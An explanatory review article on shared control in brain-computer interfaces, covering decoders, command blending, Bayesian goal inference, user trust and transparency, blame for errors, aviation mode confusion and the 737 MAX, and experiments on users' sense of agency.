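# Trust and Transparency in Brain-Computer Interfaces and Other Shared-Control Systems

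## What is shared control, and how much do brain-computer interfaces now decide for their users?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns recorded brain activity into commands or text. People who have lost movement or speech can use one to write or to steer a cursor, a wheelchair or a robot arm. In many of these systems, software uses a camera or other sensors to track the surroundings, infers what the user is trying to do, and supplies part of the movement. Engineers call this shared control, or shared autonomy, because the user and the machine both shape the action of one device. The machine may do as little as stop a wheelchair before it hits a wall. In the most automated systems, the user picks an object and the machine does everything else.

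### From brain signal to command

Non-invasive BCIs mostly use electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG equipment is affordable and portable, but blinks, muscle movements and electrical interference often obscure the brain signal (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, 2025). Other BCIs are surgically implanted, and may penetrate the cortex, lie on its surface or sit in the brain's veins (Tu, *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, 2026). People are starting to use these implants outside the laboratory. In June 2026, UC Davis Health reported that a person with severe paralysis was using an implanted speech and cursor BCI at home without researchers' support. In July, China Daily described a patient in Shanghai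 as the first to receive a commercially approved implant (*BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients*, 2026).

A decoder is the algorithm that translates recorded brain signals into an intended movement, choice or word. To train it, the user attempts or imagines a series of prompted movements, and the algorithm finds the signal patterns that go with each. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) built a decoder for the "AI copilot" system that Johannes Lee and colleagues (2025) present in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*. According to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, a neural network in this decoder extracts features from the EEG, and a Kalman filter, which merges a run of noisy readings into one steadier estimate, turns those features into a direction and speed.

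Eye movements also disturb EEG, so a decoder that seems to detect a user's intention may be tracking their gaze instead. To guard against this in training, Lee and colleagues displayed prompts such as "Left Leg" at any of eight places on the screen, and the cursor moved towards the prompt only if the decoded action matched the words. The direction of the participant's gaze therefore did not indicate the correct action.

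Even a careful decoder gives the user only limited control. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* (Padfield, Camilleri and colleagues, 2022) covers 66 papers on EEG control of wheelchairs, robot arms and other devices. Systems that relied on imagined limb movements tended to offer four commands or fewer, and decoder output was unstable, with sudden misreadings. Implants give more control, though not always for long. One woman in a University of Pittsburgh trial had once controlled a robot arm in up to ten dimensions of movement, but by 31 months after surgery her signals had worsened and she could manage only four (Downey, Weiss and colleagues, 2016, *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*).

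Eduardo Fernández, who directs a bioengineering institute at Miguel Hernández University in Elche, makes the case for machine help in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025). Much of what people do with these devices has a goal, such as reaching a glass of water or an icon on a screen. Identifying the goal is the hard part, but once it is known, the movements are fairly stereotyped and software can assist with them.

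### Dividing the work

In the most limited form of shared control, the user steers and the machine prevents collisions. Some mobile robots reviewed by Padfield and colleagues use infrared or ultrasound sensors to stop near an obstacle, and the user then has to steer round it by brain signal, which is tedious. Other robots steer round obstacles by themselves. One of them kept as far as possible from every obstacle and ignored the user's commands while doing so. This prevents crashes, but it also keeps the user from driving the robot up to a table to look at what is on it.

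A telepresence robot from 2015 solved this problem by treating an object as attractive if the decoded command pointed towards it and as repellent otherwise. Runs with this help were 33 per cent faster than runs on the decoder alone and took 15 fewer commands. So even collision avoidance involves some guess about what the user wants if it is to be useful in a furnished room.

At the other end, the user chooses a goal and the machine carries it out. Padfield and colleagues describe a wheelchair that plans the route and drives to a destination the user picks from a menu. Zhang, Dossa and colleagues tested this kind of control with a robot arm for household tasks in *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026). The 18 healthy participants looked at an object to select it and used imagined movement to choose an action such as "Place" or "Use".

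*NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) went further in delegating control to the machine. Its system reads a brief stretch of motor-cortex activity once and keeps it as the goal. A neural network trained on demonstrations of grasping then moves the arm using camera images and joint positions, with no further input from the brain. The system completed 81 per cent of grasps across 132 test scenes when given the full pattern of neural activity, and 69 per cent when given only a label for the decoded direction. The neural data came from earlier recordings of monkeys and the arm was simulated, so no person has yet used the system live.

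Some hybrid systems also switch control partway through a task. The user steers the robot hand until it is close to an object, and an automatic controller then completes the grasp. This spares the user the fiddliest part of the task, but Padfield and colleagues doubt that it suits a crowded table, where the hand's distance from an object is a poor guide to which one the user wants.

### Blending two commands

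Blending avoids the abrupt change of hands. The machine computes a command of its own at every moment and mixes it with the user's. Farhadi and colleagues give the usual formula, a weighted sum:

u = (1 − a) u_user + a u_machine

Here u_user is the command decoded from the user, u_machine is the command the software would give, and u is the command the device receives. Each might be a velocity or a force. The weight a runs from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the machine does. Suppose the user's command is to move an arm left at 10 centimetres a second, the machine's is to move it right at the same speed, and a is 0.7. The arm moves right at 4 centimetres a second, so the only visible effect of the user's command is to slow the arm's movement in the wrong direction.

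The split of control then depends on how the system sets a. In *Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) proposed that a should depend on how good the machine's prediction is. Their robot compares the user's path so far with the most efficient path to each object in reach. If the user's path would be a long detour on the way to the cup, the cup is probably not the goal. The comparison gives a probability for each object (the machine's belief). The likeliest object becomes the inferred goal, and a rises with its probability.

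How steeply the robot's share of control should rise with its confidence depends on the user's preferences and the situation. "Timid" assistance keeps that share low even when the robot is confident, and "aggressive" assistance sets it high even when the robot is unsure. Dragan and Srinivasa found that users preferred aggressive help on tasks that were very hard to do unaided and timid help when the robot had guessed wrong. On easy tasks, some users liked the small gain in speed from aggressive help, while others wanted to stay in charge.

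Downey and colleagues put blending into an arm for two people with tetraplegia, paralysis affecting all four limbs, both of whom had implanted electrodes. A camera recognised objects on a table, and the software placed an imaginary cone, 25 centimetres long, around the best approach to each. Outside the cone the user had full control of where the hand went. Once the hand entered it, the software inferred that the user wanted that object. Let D be the remaining distance to the grasping position, scaled so that it is 1 at the far end of the cone and 0 at the object. The machine's weight was then

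a = 1 / (1 + e^(11.6D − 6.9))

The machine contributed about 1 per cent of the command at the far end of the cone, 75 per cent halfway in, and 99.9 per cent at the grasping position. (The original paper expresses the same curve as the user's weight rather than the machine's.) Closing the hand was still up to the user.

On a standard test of moving cubes, one participant succeeded in 78 per cent of trials with computer help and 22 per cent without it. The other succeeded in 46 per cent with help and never without it. Neither knew in advance which trials would include help. In the successful trials, some form of help was active for about half the time.

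"Confidence" in this system, however, measures only nearness. A hand that drifts into the cone through a decoding error gets as much help as one the user steered there on purpose. The user could cancel the help by steering out again, and Downey and colleagues filmed one participant doing so after the software had selected the wrong cube. But their formula gives the user's command less weight as the hand advances, and by three quarters of the distance it counts for about 2 per cent. Mistakes were rare in practice, though. With two cubes on the table, the participant who tried the task lifted the wrong one in one of 24 trials.

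### What the UCLA copilot did

The UCLA system shows how much such help can add when the brain signal is poor. It had two copilots, one for a cursor and one for a robot arm. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports four participants, three without motor impairments and one man paralyzed from the waist down. All wore an EEG cap, and the decoder turned their brain signals into movement as described above.

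In the cursor task, participants had to reach eight targets arranged in a circle and stay on each for half a second. The cursor copilot was a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward). *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that, with its help, the man with paralysis hit targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate, and the other participants at 2.1 times theirs.

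For the arm task, an image-recognition model used a camera feed to locate four blocks and the four crosses marking where they belonged. The participant steered the arm over the table, and whenever it came within 2.54 centimetres of the centre of an available block or cross, it picked up or put down a block by itself. He moved all four blocks in about six and a half minutes with this copilot, but could not do the task without it.

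The supplement to the study by Lee and colleagues also reports a simpler test, with one block to move to one cross. He succeeded in none of 32 trials without the copilot and in 10 of 32 with it, while the other three participants together went from 25 successes in 80 trials to 63. His success rate in the four-block task was much higher, at 93 per cent, which presumably means 26 of the 28 blocks he had to place over seven runs. The rules of the two tasks help explain the gap. A single-block trial ended as soon as he put the block down anywhere, or after 40 seconds of movement, whereas in the longer task he could go back and correct mistakes. The longer task is probably the fairer test of an assistive device, but the copilot enabled him to finish it without making him accurate at the first attempt.

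On four of those seven runs, the arm chose its target using an earlier rule that took account of the direction of the decoded movement. Under that rule, it once acted on a goal the user did not have and picked up the wrong block. The error wasted about five seconds.

Fernández told Science Media Centre Spain that the work was a preliminary proof of concept. The study had one patient and no control group, and its tasks did not imitate daily life. The lack of a control group matters less for judging whether the copilot helped this man, since he did the same tasks with and without it, but it matters a good deal for judging whether it would help others. Lee and colleagues tested two more people with paraplegia but stopped after a day with each, because their attempted leg movements did not produce a clear enough EEG signal. The main participant could presumably use his own arms, unlike many of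 the people who would need a robotic one.

Fernández thought that the copilot lightened the user's mental load without taking control away. That is true of choosing the block but less true of when to grasp it, which the arm determined from distance alone. Padfield and colleagues had already warned that as machines take on more, designers must make sure the controller does not override the user's will. They suggested that commercial BCIs might need an adjustable level of help, because people differ in how much they want. Experiments have directly tested whether users feel less in control, which is a separate question from whether they are.

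### Trust, reliance, reliability and transparency

Reliability is how often the machine is right in given conditions. A robotic arm that finds the intended block nine times in ten on a clear table may do far worse on a cluttered one. Trust is a person's attitude that the machine will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is what the person does, either letting the machine act or taking over. Transparency is how well users can tell what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next.

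A user's trust in a copilot can easily differ from how much they rely on it or how reliable it is. Someone with no use of their arms may rely on a copilot they distrust because they can't move the block without it. Another user may trust a copilot fully after an afternoon of easy tasks, before anyone knows how reliable it is on hard ones.

Farhadi and colleagues list trust and transparency among the things that become problematic as machine autonomy increases, since users may struggle to understand what the system has decided, especially without feedback or explanation. When a decoder drives a cursor directly, the user can see its errors because the cursor veers off course. A good copilot hides these errors, because the cursor moves straight to the target whether the decoder read the user's intent correctly or the copilot corrected a bad reading. One participant in Dragan and Srinivasa's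 work welcomed a robot's help as long as the user could see that it was going about the right task.

Smooth movement is weak evidence that the system has identified the user's intended goal. Participants in Downey and colleagues' study recognised when assistance was active, but a user can know that the machine is helping without knowing which object it has selected. This gap widens as the user delegates more. Li and colleagues point out that in a system like NI-ACT, a wrong goal can persist for the whole episode while the robot carries out each movement smoothly. A person watching might find out only as the fingers closed that the arm had reached for the wrong object.

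## Why can users not tell what the device has decided?

A robot arm heading for the wrong object can look just like one heading for the right object for most of its path. The user sees the movement but not the reason for it, which is a set of probabilities the software assigns to the objects within reach, unless someone builds a display to show them. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who steers an arm towards a tissue with a cup close by. The robot correctly infers that the user wants the tissue and begins to help, but the most efficient path to the tissue could also lead to the cup, so the user can't tell whether to let go of the joystick or keep steering.

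### How the machine infers a goal

Many of these systems start from a fixed list of possible goals. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) sets out the problem in a form that later systems share: the user wants one goal on the list, the software does not know which, and the user's inputs are the evidence. After each input, the software revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

b_new(g) = P(input | g) × b_old(g) / S

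Here b(g) is the probability the software assigns to goal g, and P(input | g) is how likely the input would be if the user wanted g. S is the sum of the same product over every goal on the list, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

P(input | g) has to come from a model of how people steer. Liu and colleagues assume that users tend to choose inputs that bring the arm closer to their goal without much effort. They give each possible input a score R, which is how much closer it brings the arm to the goal minus a penalty for effort, and make its probability proportional to e^(βR). The parameter β describes how precisely the user steers, from noisy inputs at low values to almost perfect steering at high ones.

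If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, any sensible input brings the arm closer to both. The input is about equally likely whichever one the user wants, so it gives the software little evidence of the user's goal. The user also learns little about the software's choice from watching the arm, because it would move in nearly the same way toward either object.

An invented example shows how slowly the software's estimate of what the user wants can recover from an error. A glass and a mug stand 10 centimetres apart, each about 60 centimetres from the robot's hand. The user wants the glass, but the software starts with even odds. Each decoded input has a probability of 0.6 of pointing to the object the user wants and 0.4 of pointing to the other one.

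Now the decoder misreads three inputs in a row, and all three seem to point to the mug. The software's belief in the mug rises from 0.5 to 0.60, then 0.69, then 0.77:

0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.216 / 0.280 = 0.77

The decoder reads the next three inputs correctly. Each one cancels an earlier mistake, so after six inputs the belief has fallen through 0.69 and 0.60 to its starting value of 0.5. The software needs three more correct inputs to reach 0.77 for the glass.

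Suppose the software updates twice a second and the arm moves at 10 centimetres a second towards the likelier object, ignoring the user's share of the movement. In the three seconds the software takes to return to even odds, the arm covers up to 30 centimetres, half the distance to the mug. Even then, it is only about 5 centimetres from the direct path to the glass. The gap was half that when the estimated probability of the mug was highest, so the user had little reason to object when a correction would have taken the least effort.

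A belief of 0.77 is accurate if the figures of 0.6 and 0.4 are right, because the software will favour the wrong object about 23 times in 100 when three inputs agree. If the designers had wrongly assumed 0.8 and 0.2, three agreeing inputs would produce a belief of 0.98, but the software would still be wrong about 23 times in 100. Misreadings may also come in runs, because EEG signals drift and attention lapses, but the simple form of the update treats every input as independent evidence.

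The belief matters to the user because it often determines who is in control. In Liu and colleagues' controller, the robot's share of control starts to grow once its belief in one goal passes 0.6. At a belief of 0.77, with the arm close to the object, that share is 43 per cent of the way from its minimum to its maximum. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely. Letting go is therefore the right choice only when the robot has inferred the right goal, and the user has to choose without knowing whether it has.

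Liu and colleagues write that users keep steering even when the robot is right, because nothing tells them they can stop, so the help saves them much less effort than it should. They also write that users notice the robot's mistakes only once the arm has clearly strayed, and then have to steer hard to bring it back.

### When there is no single goal to see

Some systems help with several goals at once instead of waiting for one to become likely. If a glass and a mug are both ahead, moving forward is useful whichever one the user wants. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) gives a practical reason for this approach. In a feeding experiment, a method that predicted the goal before assisting took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the confidence level it needed to start, and it gave help only 31 per cent of the time.

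That is a sensible way to save time, but it makes the motion even harder to interpret. A forward movement might mean that the software rates the glass higher, the mug higher, or both equally. A user who takes the movement as a sign that the robot has understood may be assuming a decision that the software has not made.

The list of goals can also be incomplete. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (2021), which tests ways of displaying the robot's belief, states the usual condition that the objects can be anywhere in reach but the robot must know their possible locations beforehand. Bayes' rule divides probability only among the goals on the list. If the user wants something else, the probabilities still add up to 1, so the software can assign a very high probability to a goal the user never had.

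*Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) shows this happening with a real robot arm. The user wanted to open a drawer, but the only goals the robot could recognise were a notepad and a roll of tape. The notepad was next to the drawer, so the user's first movements fitted it well, and the robot gradually settled on it as the goal. When the user kept steering towards the drawer, the user's commands and the robot's opposed each other and the arm got stuck. The study used this case to illustrate a weakness that its own method was meant to fix, so the case doesn't show how often such deadlocks occur. To the user, the arm would have seemed to have stopped working, with nothing to indicate that the drawer wasn't among the robot's possible goals.

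Bayesian software at least assigns each object a probability, which a designer could show on a screen. Farhadi and colleagues list ease of interpretation as a strength of probabilistic methods, and note that neural networks trained to infer intentions from behaviour often lack it. A network that turns signals directly into movement may have no list of goals to display.

### Why a BCI makes errors harder to trace

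Joystick users know what they told the machine to do because they can feel their own hand, but BCI users can't feel the signal that the electrodes pick up. *Designing Future BCIs* (Quek, Höhne and colleagues, 2012) points out that they see only what the system does in response. When it does the wrong thing, they cannot know whether the fault was in their input, the computer's interpretation, or both. At the time, the field considered 70 per cent accuracy acceptable, so a user might face this problem on three selections out of ten.

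Shared control adds more possible sources of error. Suppose the arm swings to the left of the glass. The user's attention may have wandered, producing a poor brain signal. The decoder may have misread a good signal. The system may have wrongly inferred that the user wants the mug, or the motion planner may be steering the arm around a bottle to reach the glass. Each case calls for a different response: concentrating harder, recalibrating the decoder, steering firmly away from the mug, or doing nothing. A user who guesses wrong can make matters worse. For example, a user who responds to a harmless detour by imagining the movement in a new way gives the decoder a pattern it was not trained on.

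Interviews in *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces* (Tarara, Przybył and colleagues, 2025) show how confusing this can be even without a copilot. Seven healthy volunteers wearing a consumer EEG headset tried to play "Soft Kitty" on a five-key virtual piano by imagining a different movement for each key: closing the left or right hand, bending to the left or right, or moving the tongue. After each prompt, the screen highlighted the classifier's guess at the intended key and updated it every half second.

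The classifier was poor, with participants' scores in the final test ranging from 17 to 36 per cent, when random guessing among the five keys would be right 20 per cent of the time. All seven participants said they had only partial or low control. One said, "I'm just not sure if sometimes the computer didn't do it." Another thought they had probably triggered the process, but that what they were trying to think about no longer entirely determined which key lit up. Three suspected that the feedback was random, and for two of the seven it was close to random.

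Tarara and colleagues told the participants to change their mental strategy when the wrong key lit up, and all of them did. Four concentrated on a different sensation in the movement, two imagined it faster, and one switched to the other side of the body. Two took the errors as a measure of how hard a movement was to imagine. But much of the problem was probably in the headset and the classifier. The headset had no electrodes over the central area of the scalp, where imagined movement shows up best, and the classifier did far better on its training data than on new data. The participants could change only their mental strategy, and the instructions had encouraged them to think the problem was there.

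Participants' reasons for feeling in control were no more reliable. One participant became more confident towards the end because no key lit up when they weren't thinking about any movement. But the piano classifier chose among five movements and had no option for rest, so the keys may have stayed dark only because of a pause between prompts.

This was a small study of healthy people in a single two-and-a-half-hour session, with equipment well below the standard of a medical system. Tarara and colleagues say their interview was not detailed enough to explore the feeling of control fully. A better decoder would make fewer errors, but it would not give the user any new way to explain those that remain. A copilot would add causes of error that the piano did not have.

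A copilot that hides errors can also hinder learning. Quek and colleagues warn that people cannot improve their performance if they believe they are controlling a BCI by themselves when the automation is doing the work. They also leave open the research question of how a system might help invisibly, so that the user still feels in control. Hiding the help conflicts with helping users improve, at least while they are learning.

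### Who gets the blame

People who can't trace an error still tend to blame someone for it. In *What is it like to use a BCI?*, an interview study by Kögel and colleagues, a user called Wolfgang first supposed that he hadn't concentrated hard enough, then wondered whether the measurement had been poor or the computer had had too little time. Another participant got annoyed with herself after a wrong command. *Consent in flux*, a 2026 article on informed consent, takes such remarks to mean that users tend to hold themselves responsible because the device has come to feel like part of them. Wolfgang's answer only partly fits that reading, because he also spoke of errors that "occurred" rather than mistakes he had made. He seems to have been more unsure of the cause than ready to accept the blame.

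Research on other machines might lead one to expect less self-blame as the device does more. Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, ran an experiment that varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. When the robot was more autonomous, participants gave it more of the credit and more of the blame, and gave less of both to themselves and to other participants. When it explained itself, they blamed the other participants less, but they did not blame the robot any less. Explanation reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous. (Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, describes the result as greater blame of the robot, which goes beyond Kim and Hinds's own summary.)

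A hospital case helps explain the effect on bystanders. *Blaming yourself, your partner, or an unexpected event* (Hsiung, León and colleagues, 2023) describes how nurses blamed their co-workers when a delivery robot behaved inexplicably, assuming that somebody must have disturbed it. An explanation from the robot would have cleared the co-workers. When an assistive arm behaves inexplicably at home, the person wrongly blamed might be a carer who moved a cup, or the user.

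Other results differ on whom people blame when a shared task goes badly. Hsiung and colleagues cite a study of a computer game in which a player and a machine steered a ball together. Players took the credit when they won and blamed the machine when they lost. In Hsiung and colleagues' own experiment, 55 people each carried a weighted box along a path with a partner. Those who met no surprising event tended to blame themselves for a bad result, while those who met one divided the blame about evenly. The partners were human, so the finding may not apply to machines, but it suggests one reason why BCI users so readily suspect their own concentration, which is that a misread brain signal leaves them no visible event to blame.

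Meier, Wylie and Laham note in *Who's to Blame?* that earlier research on blame looked at one agent acting alone or at machines under human supervision, and that little is known about cases where a person and a machine each act independently. A blended command is even harder to judge because neither the person nor the machine produced it alone.

The brain's reaction to mistakes might help a little. People produce a characteristic EEG response when they notice an error, and *Errare machinale est* reviews systems that detect this response and cancel the wrong command. Dimova-Edeleva, Ehrlich and Cheng (2022), in *Brain computer interface to distinguish between self and other related errors*, had 11 people follow a path together with a machine, and found that the size of the response differed between the participants' errors and the machine's. A copilot could use this difference to learn whom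 the user holds responsible for an error. But if the user has misjudged the cause, the copilot will learn that misjudgement.

### Mode confusion and the 737 MAX

Pilots faced a similar problem decades ago. An autopilot has many modes, and the same action by the pilot can have different effects in each. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied what happens when pilots lose track of which mode is active. Some modes change without any command from the crew, such as when the aircraft reaches a set altitude, and the only sign may be a small label on a display. The pilot then acts correctly for a mode that is no longer active, or fails to step in because the aircraft seems to be doing what it should.

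In January 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. French investigators thought one of the most likely explanations was that the crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated the same entry as 3,300 feet a minute, a far steeper descent.

Blended control also has something like modes, though the change from one to the next is gradual. In the arm that Downey and colleagues built, the user's command lost nearly all its weight as the hand approached an object, so the same brain signal had very different effects depending on where the hand was. A user who tried to steer away late and got almost no response could easily have concluded that the decoder had failed.

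Mode confusion concerns automation that pilots know about, but most pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had never heard of the aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual, with the US regulator's agreement. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. It relied on one sensor at a time and could act again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

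In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, the software that automatically pushes down the nose of a Boeing 737 MAX, on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The same aircraft had the same fault on a flight the previous day. That crew did not know what was moving the stabiliser, but they switched off its motor and landed safely.

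With both MCAS and assistive devices, software took part of the control based on an inference that its operators could not see, and they had to work out what was happening from the movement alone. However, disclosure can do less for BCI users than it could have done for pilots. A page in the manual would have told pilots that MCAS existed and when it acted. A BCI user may know that there is a software copilot, and even how it works, and still not know which object it has selected this time. Pilots also train for failures and have instruments and a colleague to check against. On the other hand, a wrongly chosen cup is seldom dangerous, and the user usually has time to put it back.

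BCI users may find it harder than pilots to take back control. Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the Lion Air crash, but in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. Its crew had switched off the stabiliser motor, found they could not turn the stabiliser by hand at that speed, and switched the motor back on. Knowing about the system was not enough without a workable way to override it. Many people with paralysis have to override a copilot with another brain signal, which must pass through the same decoder that may have caused the error.

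## Does more machine autonomy make users feel less in control?

People who steer a robot arm with a good joystick feel less in control as software takes over more of the steering. The effect is less clear with a BCI, because the user has less control to begin with. If the decoder misreads one command in three, the arm already makes movements the user did not intend, and software that corrects them could make the user feel more in control. Few experiments have tested this directly, and most of those are small.

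### What the sense of agency is and how researchers measure it

The sense of agency is the feeling of being the one who causes an action. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, distinguishes a background feeling of control, which comes with an action without any thought about it, from an explicit judgement that "I did that". One can occur without the other. For example, if something unexpected happens when a person acts alone in a room, it may not feel like their doing, but they may still conclude that it was.

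People's sense of control can also be inaccurate. Moore writes that many pedestrian-crossing buttons do nothing because timers change the lights, and that most people who press them never notice. Similarly, a user could feel in control of an arm that software is steering.

Agency also differs from trust, which is about whether the machine will help the person reach their goal. A taxi passenger may trust the driver completely without feeling that they are driving. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) mentions reports of Tesla drivers who fell asleep with Autopilot on. Those drivers presumably trusted the car, but they can hardly have felt that they were steering. Conversely, a user with a poor decoder and no copilot may feel responsible for every movement and still doubt that the arm will reach the cup.

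The simplest way to measure agency is to ask participants to rate statements such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw". However, according to Wen and colleagues, people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate the conditions differently, even when they feel equally in control in all of them.

Intentional binding lets researchers measure people's sense of agency without asking them how in control they feel. When people choose to press a key and a tone follows, the two events seem closer together in time than when the movement is involuntary. In a common version of the test, participants estimate the delay in milliseconds, and researchers take shorter estimates as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

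Researchers disagree about what binding measures. Wen and colleagues review some studies in which binding agrees with ratings and others in which it does not. They suggest that binding may reflect how a causal link affects the perception of time, while ratings also depend on expectations and inference. Binding is also noisy, so comparing two conditions takes many trials.

Theories of agency differ on whether a machine's corrections make users feel less in control. In the comparator model, the brain predicts the result of each movement command, and a person feels agency when the actual result matches the prediction. Any visible correction by the machine should therefore weaken that feeling. But Wen and colleagues argue that when people control objects outside the body, reaching the goal matters a great deal. People can feel strong agency when they achieve their goal, even if the movement differs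 from what they predicted. A correction that brings the hand to the right cup might therefore strengthen the feeling.

### Less effort without more satisfaction

The usual evidence that users want to keep control comes from two studies of people with impairments. The first, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), trained ten people with spinal cord injuries to use a robot arm over three weeks, in weekly sessions of one to two hours. An earlier conference paper on the study, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (2010), describes the set-up. One group moved the gripper by commanding its position and angle. The other clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm went to the object and grasped it. Most participants could not pick up any of the six test objects unaided.

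By the end, both groups took about the same time to complete the tasks. The autonomous group used significantly less effort but was not correspondingly more satisfied. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, add that the average satisfaction score was higher for manual control.

This is weaker evidence for a preference than it looks, because each participant used only one of the two modes and could not compare them. The questionnaire asked how the device affected people's competence, adaptability and self-esteem, not whether they felt they had caused the arm's movements. Manual users also became much faster with practice, while the autonomous group mainly became more consistent. Mastering a difficult skill might well make people feel more competent, whether or not it affects their sense of agency.

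In the second study, *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) explored what users with mobility impairments wanted from a robot that feeds them. According to Collier and colleagues' summary, participants tended to prefer the modes that took more effort but gave them more control.

Distrust could produce the same preference. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) cites the feeding study and one other as reporting that users with little control worried about safety and lost trust after seeing failures. Someone who insists on deciding when the food moves towards their mouth may want to feel that they are causing the movement, or may want to avoid being jabbed.

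### More help, lower ratings

Collier and colleagues measured agency by asking 24 participants to rate four statements about their control over a robot arm. Participants steered the arm towards a small can with a joystick, while software blended in its own command to move straight to the can. The machine's weight in the blend, a, took five values from 0 (the participant chose the direction) to 1 (the machine did). Participants rated the statements at each value without knowing which one was in use.

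Ratings on all four statements fell as a increased. Shorter paths also tended to have lower ratings, and the correlation between path length and average agency rating was 0.52. Collier and colleagues describe this as a possible trade-off between agency and performance. But raising a both shortens the path and lowers the ratings, so path length and ratings would be correlated even if people didn't mind efficient movement. In some trials when a was high, the path was close to the shortest possible and the average rating was still above the neutral midpoint.

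The software always had the correct target, so the experiment shows that even correct help can reduce felt control. Help towards the wrong object would probably reduce it more. The "full autonomy" condition was also mild, because until the arm was very close to the can, it moved only while the participant was using the joystick, which also set its speed. A robot that starts moving by itself might reduce felt control further.

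The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. After each pair of trials, participants said which one had involved more assistance and answered the agency questions about the second. The comparison drew their attention to the amount of assistance, and may have encouraged them to give lower ratings whenever they noticed more help. The correlation also treats 120 ratings from 24 people as if they were independent, which makes it look more precise than it is. And when the machine is doing three-quarters of the steering, a low rating for "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw" is an accurate report.

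The study's attempt to explain the ratings is its most useful part for BCIs. Collier and colleagues calculated the angle between the direction the participant commanded and the direction in which the arm was told to move. Suppose the participant pushes straight ahead while the machine commands the same speed towards the can, which is 40 degrees to the left. When a is 0.5, the arm moves 20 degrees to the left of the participant's command. When a is 0.75, the difference is about 30 degrees. If the participant pushes straight towards the can, the angle is zero at any value of a.

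Trials with agency ratings below the midpoint had larger average angles. This fits the comparator model and suggests that people mind being contradicted more than they mind automation itself. Collier and colleagues propose that a robot could use the angle as a running estimate of one part of the sense of agency and adjust its help accordingly.

That would be risky with a BCI, where the software has the decoded command but not the user's intention. If the decoder reads "left" as "right" and the copilot steers left anyway, the angle is large even though the arm has done what the user wanted. A system that kept the angle small to protect agency would carry out the decoder's mistakes.

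### A robotic hand moved by imagined movement

Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, studied an EEG-controlled robotic hand with no copilot, so their results give an idea of how much control BCI users feel without a copilot's help. In the first experiment, 27 healthy participants pressed a key with their own finger and later made the robotic hand press it by imagining a movement of their right hand. A tone followed each press after one of three delays, and participants estimated how long the delay was. They also rated, from 0 to 10, to what extent the robotic hand had moved by their own will.

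Average estimates of the delay did not differ significantly between the two hands, and a Bayesian test favoured "no difference" by about five to one. Caspar and colleagues conclude that the lack of bodily sensation from the movement did not weaken the sense of agency.

The averages combine two opposite differences, though. At the shortest delay, participants estimated 210 milliseconds for their own hand and 290 for the robotic one, which would suggest weaker agency with the robot. At the longest delay, the estimates were 624 and 541 milliseconds, which would suggest the reverse. A simpler explanation is that participants gave answers closer to the middle of the range with the robotic hand because they were tired or unsure. The robotic-hand task always came second, and participants rated their mental fatigue at 6.1 out of 10 after it, compared with 3.1 after using their own hand.

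The experiment also had no condition in which the hand moved without the participant's intention. Caspar and colleagues acknowledge that they would need one to draw more reliable conclusions about agency with a BCI.

Participants rated themselves as more in control when the decoder classified their brain signals more accurately, although nobody had told them their accuracy scores. The same relationship appeared in a second experiment, in which 30 new volunteers used the hand on two consecutive days. The relationship was modest, with accuracy accounting for about 19 per cent of the variation in felt control in the first experiment and 9 per cent in the second. Practice raised average accuracy from 59.5 per cent on the first day to 61.7 per cent on the second (guessing would score 50), but participants did not feel more in control.

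In the second experiment, participants also gave slightly shorter delay estimates on trials where they felt more in control, but the correlation was only about 0.1, and the first experiment found no significant relationship. A designer who wants to know whether a particular user feels in control would learn little more from delay estimates than from asking the user.

The kind of brain signal may also matter. Nierula and colleagues had healthy people control a virtual body in two ways, one using signals from the brain's movement areas and the other using signals from its visual areas. Control through a BCI produced a sense of agency, but not equally for both methods. Activity in the movement areas was associated with feelings of agency and responsibility. Findings about imagined movement may therefore not hold for a BCI that detects which flashing light the user is looking at.

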